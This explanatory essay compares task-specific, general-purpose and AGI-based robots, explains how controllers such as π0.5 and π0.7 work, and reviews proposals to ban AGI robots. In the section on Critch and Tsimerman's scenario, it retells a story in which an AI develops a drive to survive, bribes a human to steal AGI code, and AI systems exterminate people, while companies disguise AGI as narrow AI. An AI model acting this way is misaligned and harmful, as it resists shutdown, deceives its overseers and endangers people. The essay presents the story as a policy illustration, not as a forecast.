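# Task-Specific Robots, AGI-Based Robots and Proposals to Ban the General Kind on Earth

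## What robots, narrow AI and AGI are

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, works out what to do and moves something in the physical world. Most robots in use today are task-specific. Engineers design the body and software for a fixed set of jobs, such as welding car doors or cleaning floors, and must redesign or retrain the robot to do others. Several companies are trying to build general-purpose robots, which would do many different tasks on instruction. A further possibility is the AGI-based robot, whose software would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can.

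Some people who worry about where this leads would ban some or all of the general kinds of robot. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of banning certain combinations of robot capabilities for civilian use, but they think few, if any, such restrictions would avoid putting economic competitiveness at risk. Arguments about such a ban easily go wrong because people use "humanoid", "general-purpose" and "AGI" interchangeably.

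### The parts of a robot

The sensors in a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, include a bumper switch that closes when it touches a chair leg, infrared detectors underneath that register the edge of a stair, and counters on the wheels. More expensive models also have a camera or a spinning laser that measures the distance to the walls. The actuators, the parts that turn electricity into movement, are the wheel motors, a brush motor and a suction fan. A battery supplies the power. The controller, the software between the sensors and the actuators, turns sensor readings and instructions into movement.

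Many times a second, the controller reads the sensors, updates its estimate of where the machine is on its map of the rooms, picks a direction and speed, and signals the motors. Each new reading lets it correct for errors the carpet causes in its movement. A factory arm or a self-driving car has the same basic layout, and Vermeer and colleagues count cars and drones as robots alongside household machines.

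A robot's controller need not be AI. Much of a robot vacuum's controller is ordinary programming, perhaps with a small learned component that recognises socks and cables. The controller can also run on a distant server, which receives the robot's camera images and sends back movement commands. The manufacturer can replace the controller overnight with a software update, without changing the body. Vermeer and colleagues describe robots as arms and legs whose brains could eventually be AI tools, and they warn that millions of machines may be one software update away from serving an adversary equipped with AI. They offer this as a possibility, and it depends on the body, since a vacuum cleaner with new software still has only wheels, a brush and a fan.

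### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to perform tasks without anyone spelling out how. Most modern AI consists of neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts repeatedly until the network scores well on some task.

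Narrow AI is AI trained for one task or a small set of tasks, and it needs retraining for new ones. Some narrow systems outperform every human at their task, including Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose AI is a single system that handles a wide variety of tasks without retraining for each. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Each can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a computer program.

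AGI is harder to define. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in an article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Definitions have since diverged. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as AI that acts largely on its own and does most work of economic value better than people do. Aguirre, whose essay argues against building AGI, defines it as a single system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans don't qualify as general intelligences, because a true AGI could learn anything that any agent can learn, and there are things no human can learn. By September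 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

Two published definitions are precise enough to compare, and they differ in ways that bear on robots.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, rates AI systems on generality and performance. Generality is the breadth of what a system can do. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is how well the system does its tasks compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and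 a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that level, so it may have some gaps. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many older definitions of AGI, and in 2023 they knew of no public system that had reached it.

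*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this by adapting the tests that psychologists give to people, covering ten domains that include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. This makes the definition much less tolerant of gaps, since a system with full marks everywhere else but no ability to store long-term memories would score 90% and not be AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, and scored 57% overall. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%.

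Neither definition requires physical skill. Morris and colleagues say that the ability to perform physical tasks adds to a system's generality but is not a precondition for AGI. They allow that some knowledge of the world may come only from having a body, in which case robots might play a part in developing AGI even though the definition doesn't require them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. One standard version of the psychological theory they start from lists sixteen broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they dropped the six physical or sensory ones. The closest their tests come to manual dexterity is measuring the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse.

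Other researchers weigh the body differently. Gary Marcus, who is one of the co-authors of the 2025 definition, had earlier proposed five tests for AGI, and one of them was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which takes a robot. Burnell and colleagues, in a newer Google DeepMind framework, list control of "a body or robotic actuators" as one ability within one of ten mental faculties, and give touch, smell and the sense of temperature only a passing mention because their importance for intelligence is unclear. How much a bodiless system would lose under that scheme depends on how testers combine scores within a faculty, and Burnell and colleagues do not fix a method. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes furthest. It proposes a measure of generality in which

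G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score).

On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model that got perfect marks for every kind of reasoning but could not sense or move would score 0.5. Under the Hendrycks definition, the same model would lose no points for lacking a body.

Under most definitions, a system could qualify as AGI even if it could not fold a towel. Giving a robot an AGI controller therefore does not guarantee that the robot will be dexterous, though one would expect the controller to learn.

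People disagree about whether the strongest models of late 2026 are already AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said "I do think we're there" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 is only "almost" AGI, and his definition covers only intellectual work on a computer.

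No generally accepted test exists to settle the matter, so there is no agreement on whether AGI-based robots are possible today. If Brockman is right, anyone who connects Astra to a mechanical arm and lets it control the arm has built one, while Mollick's view implies that nobody has. General-purpose robots do not raise this difficulty, because they are defined by the range of tasks they can take on.

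### Two scales of generality

The usual definitions of AGI describe at most a controller, but a robot also has a body, so it helps to consider the generality of each separately. The generality of the body is the range of tasks the hardware could perform under the best imaginable controller. The generality of the controller is the range of tasks the software could direct if it had a suitable body. A robot can currently do only the tasks that its hardware permits and its controller can direct. Its latent capability is the set of tasks that its hardware and computer could handle but its present software cannot, and a software change could make these tasks possible.

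Researchers often use a single scale instead. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025), a review of AI systems with bodies, ranks robots by levels modelled on the five levels of autonomous driving. Even so, some levels set separate requirements for the body. At one level it must be sturdy enough for the target task, and at another it must also be responsive enough for longer and more complex sequences of action. A single scale is convenient for tracking progress, but it doesn't suit a machine that would rank high on one of the two separate scales and near the bottom of the other. Legislators would probably have the most trouble with those machines.

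Four examples show how far the scales can come apart.

| Machine | Body | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a car factory | Fairly narrow with its torch on; wider with another tool | Narrow: repeats a programmed path |
| Robot vacuum | Narrow: rolls, brushes, sucks | Narrow: maps rooms and covers the floor |
| Humanoid running one fixed routine | General: legs, arms and hands | Narrow: replays one sequence of movements |
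| Simple arm directed by a remote general model | Limited: grips and moves small things within reach | General: interprets new instructions |

The welding arm is less specialised than it looks, because the same joints can load boxes if someone swaps the torch for a gripper and writes the program. The vacuum is narrow even though it can clean rooms it has never mapped, because handling new rooms is part of its one job. The humanoid may be the most impressive of the four to watch, but it can do the least on request. An inspector who took the simple arm apart would learn almost nothing about how general the robot is, because the model that directs it runs in a data centre elsewhere.

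The labels "humanoid", "general-purpose" and "AGI-based" pick out different sets of machines. "Humanoid" describes only a robot's shape, so it applies to the humanoid with its fixed routine, which is neither general-purpose nor AGI-based. The simple arm looks nothing like a person, but if it will sort screws, press buttons and stir paint when asked, it is a general-purpose robot with a modest range of tasks. It is AGI-based only if the remote model is AGI, and today's general-purpose AI may well fall short of that. The vacuum cleaner, if directed by a remote AGI, would be AGI-based but neither humanoid nor general-purpose. The AGI could discuss philosophy or plan a military campaign, but through the vacuum cleaner it could physically do little more than clean the floor.

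The labels can also overlap. A humanoid under AGI control that did housework, nursing and building repairs would fit all three. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about a similar kind of robot, which combines AGI with high mobility, dexterous manipulation and plenty of onboard computing power but need not be humanoid. They think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they expect robots that are narrow in both hardware and software to keep spreading.

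A ban on humanoids would therefore cover the machine with the fixed routine but not the versatile arm. A ban on general-purpose robots would cover machines that companies are developing now, and nobody would have to decide what counts as AGI. A ban on AGI-based robots might apply to nothing yet, or to any device that someone connects to a leading model, depending on whether the leading models of late 2026 are AGI, which is disputed. Should governments ban either of the general kinds on Earth, and could they enforce a ban?

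## How task-specific and general-purpose robots work

If a glass of orange juice spills on a kitchen counter and drips onto the floor, a task-specific mopping robot can mop the floor. A general-purpose robot with arms can also try to wipe the counter. Engineers can check the mopping robot fairly thoroughly before it goes on sale, but they can test only a sample of what the general-purpose robot might do, because the two robots turn what they sense into movement differently.

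### The spill and the mopping robot

The mopping robot relies on a map. On earlier runs, its controller divided the floor into squares a few centimetres wide and marked each as free, blocked or unknown. The owner has since drawn a line around the rug on the map. When the owner taps "kitchen" in the app, the controller looks up the kitchen's squares, plans parallel lanes across them and drives the robot along the lanes with a wet pad lowered.

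The controller is always in one of a handful of states, such as docked, travelling, mopping, backing off or stopped. Each state permits only certain actions, and fixed rules determine when the controller changes state. If the bumper closes during mopping, the robot backs off and turns. If an edge detector loses the floor, the wheels stop. The controller has no representation of juice. The robot wipes the puddle because it is on the kitchen floor, and would go over a dry floor in the same way. Some more expensive models can recognise a wet patch and go over it twice, which adds one event and one rule. If the glass has rolled onto the floor, the robot treats it as an obstacle and leaves it there, along with the juice on the counter.

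With so few states and actions, engineers can work out many of the machine's limits on paper. Say that it weighs 4 kilograms and that its motors can't push it past 0.3 metres per second. Its energy in a collision is then at most

½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules,

which is about the energy of an apple that falls nine centimetres. Stairs call for a different sum. If the controller needs 0.02 seconds to react and braking takes off 1 metre per second every second, the robot travels

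0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 0.05 metres

before it stops, so the edge detectors have to sit a little more than five centimetres ahead of the wheels. The figures are invented, but an engineer can do the same sums for a real product and then confirm them on a real staircase.

These calculations hold only inside the robot's operational domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which it is designed and approved. For the mopping robot, that might be hard indoor floors on one level, which would exclude a wet ramp.

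### The spill and the general-purpose robot

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, gave a robot commands such as "wipe the spill" in a kitchen that was not in its training data. The robot, described in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), has two arms with six joints each, a two-fingered gripper on each arm, a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, and four cameras. Its controller, also called π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. The company started with a model trained on pictures and text from the web, then trained it on recordings of robots at work so that it would imitate their movements.

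The model takes in the command, the camera images and the current positions of the joints. Its language part outputs a short phrase that names the next step, such as "pick up the cloth". This phrase is the whole plan at that moment, and the model outputs a new one as the scene changes.

Another part of the network turns the phrase into movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into a short run of positions for the arms, grippers and torso, along with speeds for the wheels. Black and colleagues write the whole process as a product of two probabilities:

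P(movements, phrase | senses, command) = P(phrase | senses, command) × P(movements | senses, phrase).

The last term does not include the command. The part that moves the arms works only from the phrase the planning part outputs, so if that phrase is "pick up the vase", the arms will reach for the vase, perhaps very skilfully, whatever the command was.

Low-level motor control is the simplest stage. Fifty times a second the model issues a set of 18 or 19 target numbers, depending on the robot, and a small program for each joint pushes the joint towards its target. In its most basic form the rule is

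push = a × (target position − actual position) − b × (speed of the joint),

where a and b are constants. The joint gets a harder push the further it lags, and the second term keeps it from overshooting. Black and colleagues add no separate path planning and no collision detection. In the mopping robot, a closed bumper switch stops the wheels whatever else the software is doing. In π0.5, a mug next to the spill stays upright only if the network has learned to move around mugs.

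A successor from April 2026, π0.7, adds pictures to the chain. A separate image model can draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as the cloth on the juice, and the movement model then acts to bring that view about (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The company also trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts, each labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. At work, the robot is prompted for top quality and no mistakes. The movement model runs on a powerful data-centre chip and the image model needs four more, so a household version would probably have much of its controller outside its body. Ai and colleagues place Google's Gemini Robotics (2025) in the same family, since it also starts from a model of pictures and text and separates planning from movement.

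None of this requires AGI. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, which is small compared with current chatbots. Black and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 as the planner, giving it a description of the job and a list of the most common phrases to choose from. It did worst of all the planners they compared, while π0.5's own planning did slightly better than a human expert's. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might do much better, but the result suggests that even an AGI controller might have to learn how to direct a particular robot.

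### Testing against a list of hazards

A tester can start by listing the mopping robot's hazards. It might fall down the stairs, trip someone, trap a finger, wet a socket or overheat its battery. For each hazard, the tester finds the states and events that could lead to it and tries them out. If the controller has six states and ten kinds of sensor event, a small team could test all sixty combinations.

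The list can still be incomplete. A tester who forgets about pets will miss what happens when a wet pad runs over dog mess. But someone can add the missing item and test again, and the new result remains valid until the manufacturer changes the software or hardware.

No comparable table exists for π0.5. Even if owners could use only five-word commands from a vocabulary of a thousand words, there would be 1,000⁵, or a million billion, possible commands, and each could be given in any room with any clutter. A bigger problem is that the danger often depends on what the objects are. Wiping up juice is harmless, but the same movement is dangerous if the spill is drain cleaner or the cloth ends up on a hot hob. A complete list would have to cover everything people do in kitchens with everything they keep there.

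Inspectors could at least limit the speed and strength of the arms, which they can check much as they check the mopping robot's. Those limits would help with collisions, but they would protect people less from a robot holding something sharp. π0.7 has already sliced courgettes with a kitchen knife, which Physical Intelligence kept on a lanyard.

Training data doesn't reliably limit what a robot will do, either. Ai and colleagues told their robots to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish tub, the reverse of what the training examples showed. Earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and tidy up as usual, but π0.7 was much better at following it. Customers will want this ability, but it removes an accidental safeguard, because a robot that can depart from its training when asked can also do so when the request is harmful.

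The remaining option is to test the robot on a sample of jobs. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a machine completes n independent tries without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a robot causes an accident in fewer than one job in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 jobs without an accident. After only ten such jobs, the accident rate could still be roughly one in four. These estimates apply only to jobs and rooms like the ones in the sample. Restricting the robot to a few named tasks would make at least a partial hazard list possible again, but the owner would have paid for general abilities that the robot may not use.

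### How far the generality reaches

There is no obvious point at which a robot's learned skills become general. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them all in mock homes absent from the data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. The robots also got better at picking out the object a person named, but they improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with kinds absent from the robot data.

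π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other types of robot and the web. Performance fell markedly when the researchers left out the data from other types of robot. Leaving out the web data hurt performance most on unfamiliar objects.

The main results for the two models are as follows.

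| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5: items into a drawer, clothes into a laundry basket, dishes into a sink; ten tries per task in each home | Three real homes and the objects in them | Consistent success, with credit for partly finished jobs |
| π0.7: 14 sequences of three to six instructions, including tidying and cleaning up spills | Four kitchens and two bedrooms | High share of instructions carried out |
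| π0.7: tasks from its training | Not the task | Often above 90% |
| π0.7: unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot | The task, or the pairing of task and robot | 60–80% |

The scores in the first row include partial credit, so an average score is not the share of jobs that the robot finished. A robot that gets half the dishes into the sink, for example, scores around 50%. Black and colleagues also report failures relevant to the spilled juice. The robot's own arm can hide a spill from the cameras, the gripper can fail on unfamiliar drawer handles, and the planning sometimes gets stuck in a loop, with the robot repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer.

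Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself and chose the tasks and the scoring. Ai and colleagues also admit that, with so much varied data, they can't say definitively which tasks were new to their model. For instance, no robot in the company's own data had loaded an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company.

π0.7 can do some short unfamiliar jobs straight away, such as wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker. It fails when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which has several stages and takes up to five minutes, but it can manage if a person talks it through stages such as picking up the sweet potato and opening the air fryer. Ai and colleagues then used such spoken instructions to train a planner, without anyone having to demonstrate the movements. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well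 on its own with the planner as it had with a coach. This is a problem for regulators, because a robot approved for one set of household jobs could learn others from someone just talking to it.

Skills can also transfer from one robot body to another. The company had taught laundry folding mainly on light, cheap arms. It then ran π0.7 on a pair of much heavier industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The robot folded T-shirts in 80% of tries, and it gripped the cloth from above, which suited the bigger arms better than the slanted grip in the training examples. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steered the same arms by remote control with three tries each and no practice, also succeeded about 80% of the time. A rule based only on the bodies on which a skill was taught would miss this kind of transfer.

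An 80% success rate is impressive for a robot in an unfamiliar situation but would be poor for a household appliance. Even at 90%, a robot would complete six independent jobs without a failure only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

### Remote control and the Beijing half-marathon

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show who is in control. The robot may be working alone, or a person may be coaching it in words, as with the air fryer, or steering it directly, which is called teleoperation. Someone may also have arranged the room so that the one movement the robot has practised will work. The video is evidence that the controller can do the job unaided only if the robot is working alone, and even then one success in a prepared room is weak evidence that it could do the job elsewhere.

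The humanoid half-marathon in Beijing on 19 April 2026 had both autonomous and teleoperated runners, and about 40% of the robots ran autonomously. A robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, navigated the course by itself and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or about 25 kilometres per hour. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) compares this with the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was steering it and the scoring favoured autonomy, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

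The improvement over one year was large. In 2025 the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Only six teams finished that race, and operators had to guide most of the robots throughout, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) in the state-run magazine China Today. In 2026 more than a hundred teams took part.

The race showed that a humanoid body can run fast for most of an hour without overheating or falling apart, and that software can steer it along a prepared course. But the conditions were favorable. MGR Online's Thai report *ล้มแล้วลุก! ส่องภาพฮิวแมนอยด์จีนหงายท้องหลังแซงนักวิ่งมนุษย์ ในฮาล์ฟมาราธอนปักกิ่ง* (2026) notes that the robots ran on a separate track from some 12,000 human runners for safety, and that nearly all the robots had their batteries swapped on the way. One robot fell at the line and another hit a barrier.

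Lightning's races tested only running. In August it sprinted 100 metres in 8.94 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record. Its engineers gave it legs 90 to 95 centimetres long, in imitation of elite runners, and liquid cooling derived from phones. One of them, Du Xiaodi, expects the sturdier structure and the cooling to be useful in industry later. That may well be right, but both are improvements to the robot's body. As far as the races show, Lightning is a task-specific robot in the shape of a person, and a legislator who took its time as a sign that general-purpose robots had arrived would be mistaking a better body for a more general control system.

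### Brooks's argument about touch

Robot hands are harder to get right than legs. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current training methods will not make humanoids dexterous. Brooks has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum and humanoids for factories. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when they think humanoids are about to take over.

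Humanoid makers hope that collecting a great deal of data and letting a network learn from it will work for robots as it did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in all three cases people had already worked out how to capture the right data. Speech recognition cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into bands of frequencies, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image recognition uses networks whose layout imitates the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry words across time and distance. But people have no established way to record touch, send it or play it back.

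Touch also matters a great deal. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles, goes back to straighten the matches in the box, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

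Two leading humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla, said in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people doing tasks, which contains no touch data. Teleoperation is only slightly better, because the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained this way are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel. Brooks also objects that these systems learn to turn sensor readings directly into movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

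π0.7 appeared seven months later and makes part of this look too pessimistic. Its inputs are camera images and joint positions, and Ai and colleagues mention no touch sensors. Its grippers have two parallel fingers, a design that Brooks dates to the mid-1960s. With these it peeled cucumbers and carrots, made a peanut butter sandwich and cut it in half, and turned a T-shirt the right way out. Peeling takes steady pressure on a blade, so it is harder to explain away than towels. The joint positions may help here, because a joint that lags behind its target is meeting resistance, and that is a crude sense of force. The phrases that π0.5 and π0.7 work from also go some way towards the planning that Brooks wants, although touch plays no part in adjusting it. When he writes that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough to infer how to be dexterous", he seems to underrate how much a robot can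 do with a pinch grip and good cameras.

But most of Brooks's argument still holds. Physical Intelligence's robots are not humanoids and have no jointed fingers, while the humanoid makers promise a machine that can do any manual job a person can. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 largely on data from robots that people steered, so its results don't show that video of human hands alone would be enough. Handling a match by feel is also much harder than peeling a carrot. Brooks's ten-year forecast is about profit, so laboratory tests can't settle it.

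Researchers may yet collect the missing data. Brooks himself points to a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the person's, and sensors in them record what they touch. If dexterity turns out to depend on this kind of data, robots with rich touch sensing could improve quickly. Robots without it would gain much less from the same software, so there is less reason to worry that a single update could make any humanoid already in use as capable as a person.

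## What has been proposed and what is already prohibited

People who want a prohibition in this area mostly want to ban AGI or keep it out of certain machines. Hardly anyone has called for a ban on robots because they can do many kinds of task. American law restricts robots mainly based on where they are made. A ban on AGI-based robots could therefore draw on some worked-out proposals, but there are almost none for a ban on general-purpose robots.

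### Banning AGI and keeping narrow tools

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox do not object to research on narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail or checks spelling, but they call research on AGI unethical unless careful safety design comes before it. The historian Michael Bess has also argued for forbidding AGI while keeping narrow tools. A ban of this kind would affect robots only indirectly, by keeping AGI out of them. Companies could still sell general-purpose robots with less capable controllers.

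In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives more detail about how a ban would work. He separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. He wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and full AGI. Since people disagree about what counts as AGI, he bases his rules on autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties in his own definition. He considers these most dangerous when a system has a great deal of all three.

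A company that built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. In some cases individuals could face criminal liability, and judges could order dangerous work to stop. A system that lacked one of the properties would get a "safe harbor", where a victim would have to prove fault as usual. A self-driving car would qualify because it is autonomous but narrow. So would a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable, or a highly capable general system that can't do much on its own. Aguirre hopes companies would then hold off on building full AGI until they could show it was controllable, because their leaders would be personally at risk.

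A robot running π0.7 would probably get a safe harbor too. It acts autonomously and handles a fair number of household jobs, but it could not cook a sweet potato without coaching, so its intelligence is not very high. If someone connected the same arms to a far more capable model and let it act alone, the strictest liability would apply, because Aguirre's scheme depends almost entirely on the controller rather than the hardware.

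He backs up the liability rules with limits on computation, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into a model's output in total, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. These limits are far above what today's general-purpose robots use. A powerful data-centre chip manages very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the five chips that π0.7 needs would together use

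5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 0.00005,

or 0.005% of the permitted speed. The limits would affect robots only if an enormous remote model controlled them.

Aguirre admits that computation is an imperfect measure of capability and that better algorithms could make lower limits necessary. He also thinks that prohibitions must be international, since a company can get around a local one by moving. The plan's main attraction is that chips are much easier to count than robots' abilities are to measure. However, it would do little to address worries about a strong, dexterous robot with a mediocre controller.

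### A scenario in which AGI may not act in public

A different kind of rule would let companies build AGI but restrict what it may do to other people. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine such a rule in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, in one of several stories about how AI might kill nearly everyone. They do not propose the rule, and they say that they avoid offering solutions.

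In the story, companies start selling AGI in late 2026, and public unease leads to a strong taboo against autonomous AGI systems doing anything that affects people who have not consented in advance. Narrow systems may drive cars on public roads or post films on social media, but AGI may not operate robots in public. It can suggest actions for a human to approve, or act freely in places where everyone affected has agreed.

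Companies respond by building "AGI facilities", which only consenting people may enter or communicate with. AGI runs robots inside these facilities without direct supervision, but outside them it works through employees, who spend most of their time carrying out its instructions and know that robots could do their jobs if the rules allowed it. Companies led by AGI outperform the others, and people hand over more and more of their decisions to AGI. Some firms also use AGI in public while passing it off as narrow AI.

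The rule eventually fails because of a narrow system. A social media AI, trained to imitate people, has picked up something like a desire to survive. It obtains drones and humanoids from a robotics company to play sports for its viewers, who enjoy robotic feats. Later it realises that people might switch it off and sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company. The employee, partly bribed and partly frightened, hands over the AGI's source code. A war follows, and the AGI systems later exterminate the survivors.

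The story is useful to a legislator because it shows plausible gaps in a rule that sounds sensible, but it is not evidence that any of this is likely. The rule keeps AGI away from robots in public but lets it direct human employees, who have better hands than any robot. It also depends on a line between narrow AI and AGI that Critch and Tsimerman describe as always "a judgement call". A general-purpose robot with a controller like π0.7 would fall near that line, and the story has no third category for it.

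### Banning AGI from robot controllers

Vermeer and colleagues come closest to proposing a ban on AGI-based robots. They mainly worry that an attacker could hijack many robots, and their example policies include two bans aimed at controllers. One would prohibit AGI in the operating systems of mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, which would instead use narrow AI specialised for navigation and their tasks. The other would prohibit AGI from building or downloading a robot's controller unless a human directly authorises and supervises it.

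The two bans are compatible. An AGI could still produce a narrow controller for a robot, such as a delivery robot that can find its way around a blocked street. A person would have to authorise the work, and the AGI would not control the robot once it was in use.

As worded, though, the first ban has some gaps. It covers mobile robots, vehicles and drones, so a remote AGI could apparently control an arm bolted to a bench. It also divides controllers into AGI and specialised AI, and π0.7 is neither. Taken literally, the ban would allow a robot to run π0.7, because it prohibits only AGI. But if regulators insisted that controllers be specialised narrow AI, the ban would cover general-purpose robots as well, and many more companies would object.

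Vermeer and colleagues present both bans as examples that would need careful thought before adoption. They are firmer about weapons, and think governments should ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI in all civilian contexts, even if the military may use them. They suggest that civilian and commercial robots in general could also be barred from carrying weapons. They add that mobile, dexterous robots with enough onboard computing power for AGI might need a ban in some sensitive contexts even before anyone installs AGI on them.

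Some of their restrictions depend on where a robot is used and would apply even to task-specific robots. They would generally allow robot vacuums in homes and offices, but not in military command centres or the Oval Office, where the risk of spying outweighs the labour saved.

They give the most detailed discussion of AGI bans for robots, but they do not support a general prohibition. They write that broad bans are "not likely to be desirable or feasible" outside the most sensitive combinations of capability and setting. People would first have to agree that the added safety was worth the economic loss. Inspectors would then have to check a very large number of machines, and some makers would follow the wording of the ban while defeating its purpose.

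The proposals would treat the two general kinds of robot quite differently.

| Rule | General-purpose robot without AGI | AGI-based robot |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's liability rules and computing limits | Legal, probably with ordinary liability | Strict liability if highly capable, general and autonomous; illegal if the controller exceeds the limits |
| The taboo in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario | Free to act in public if its controller counts as narrow | Closed facilities only, unless a human approves its actions |
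| Vermeer and colleagues' ban on AGI in controllers | Probably legal | Illegal if mobile |
| Vermeer and colleagues' ban on armed AGI robots | Not covered | Illegal for civilians if armed and generally capable |

None of these rules would prohibit general-purpose robots as a class. Someone who wants that has to argue for it separately.

### What "on Earth" adds

A ban that applied only on Earth would still allow general robots in space. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a similar division in *Robot* (1999), with people keeping the machines on Earth tame while unrestricted ones developed in space. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for a stricter policy of "relinquishment" in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He wanted to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies, including advanced robotics, by limiting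 the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. That leaves no obvious room for a space exemption, because whatever engineers learn by building a robot for the Moon can also be used on Earth.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected people to end up fighting over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls those who want to build them "Cosmists" and those who want to stop them "Terrans". A compromise that allowed the machines only in space, such as on the Moon, would do little to reassure Terrans if they fear that the machines could overpower humanity.

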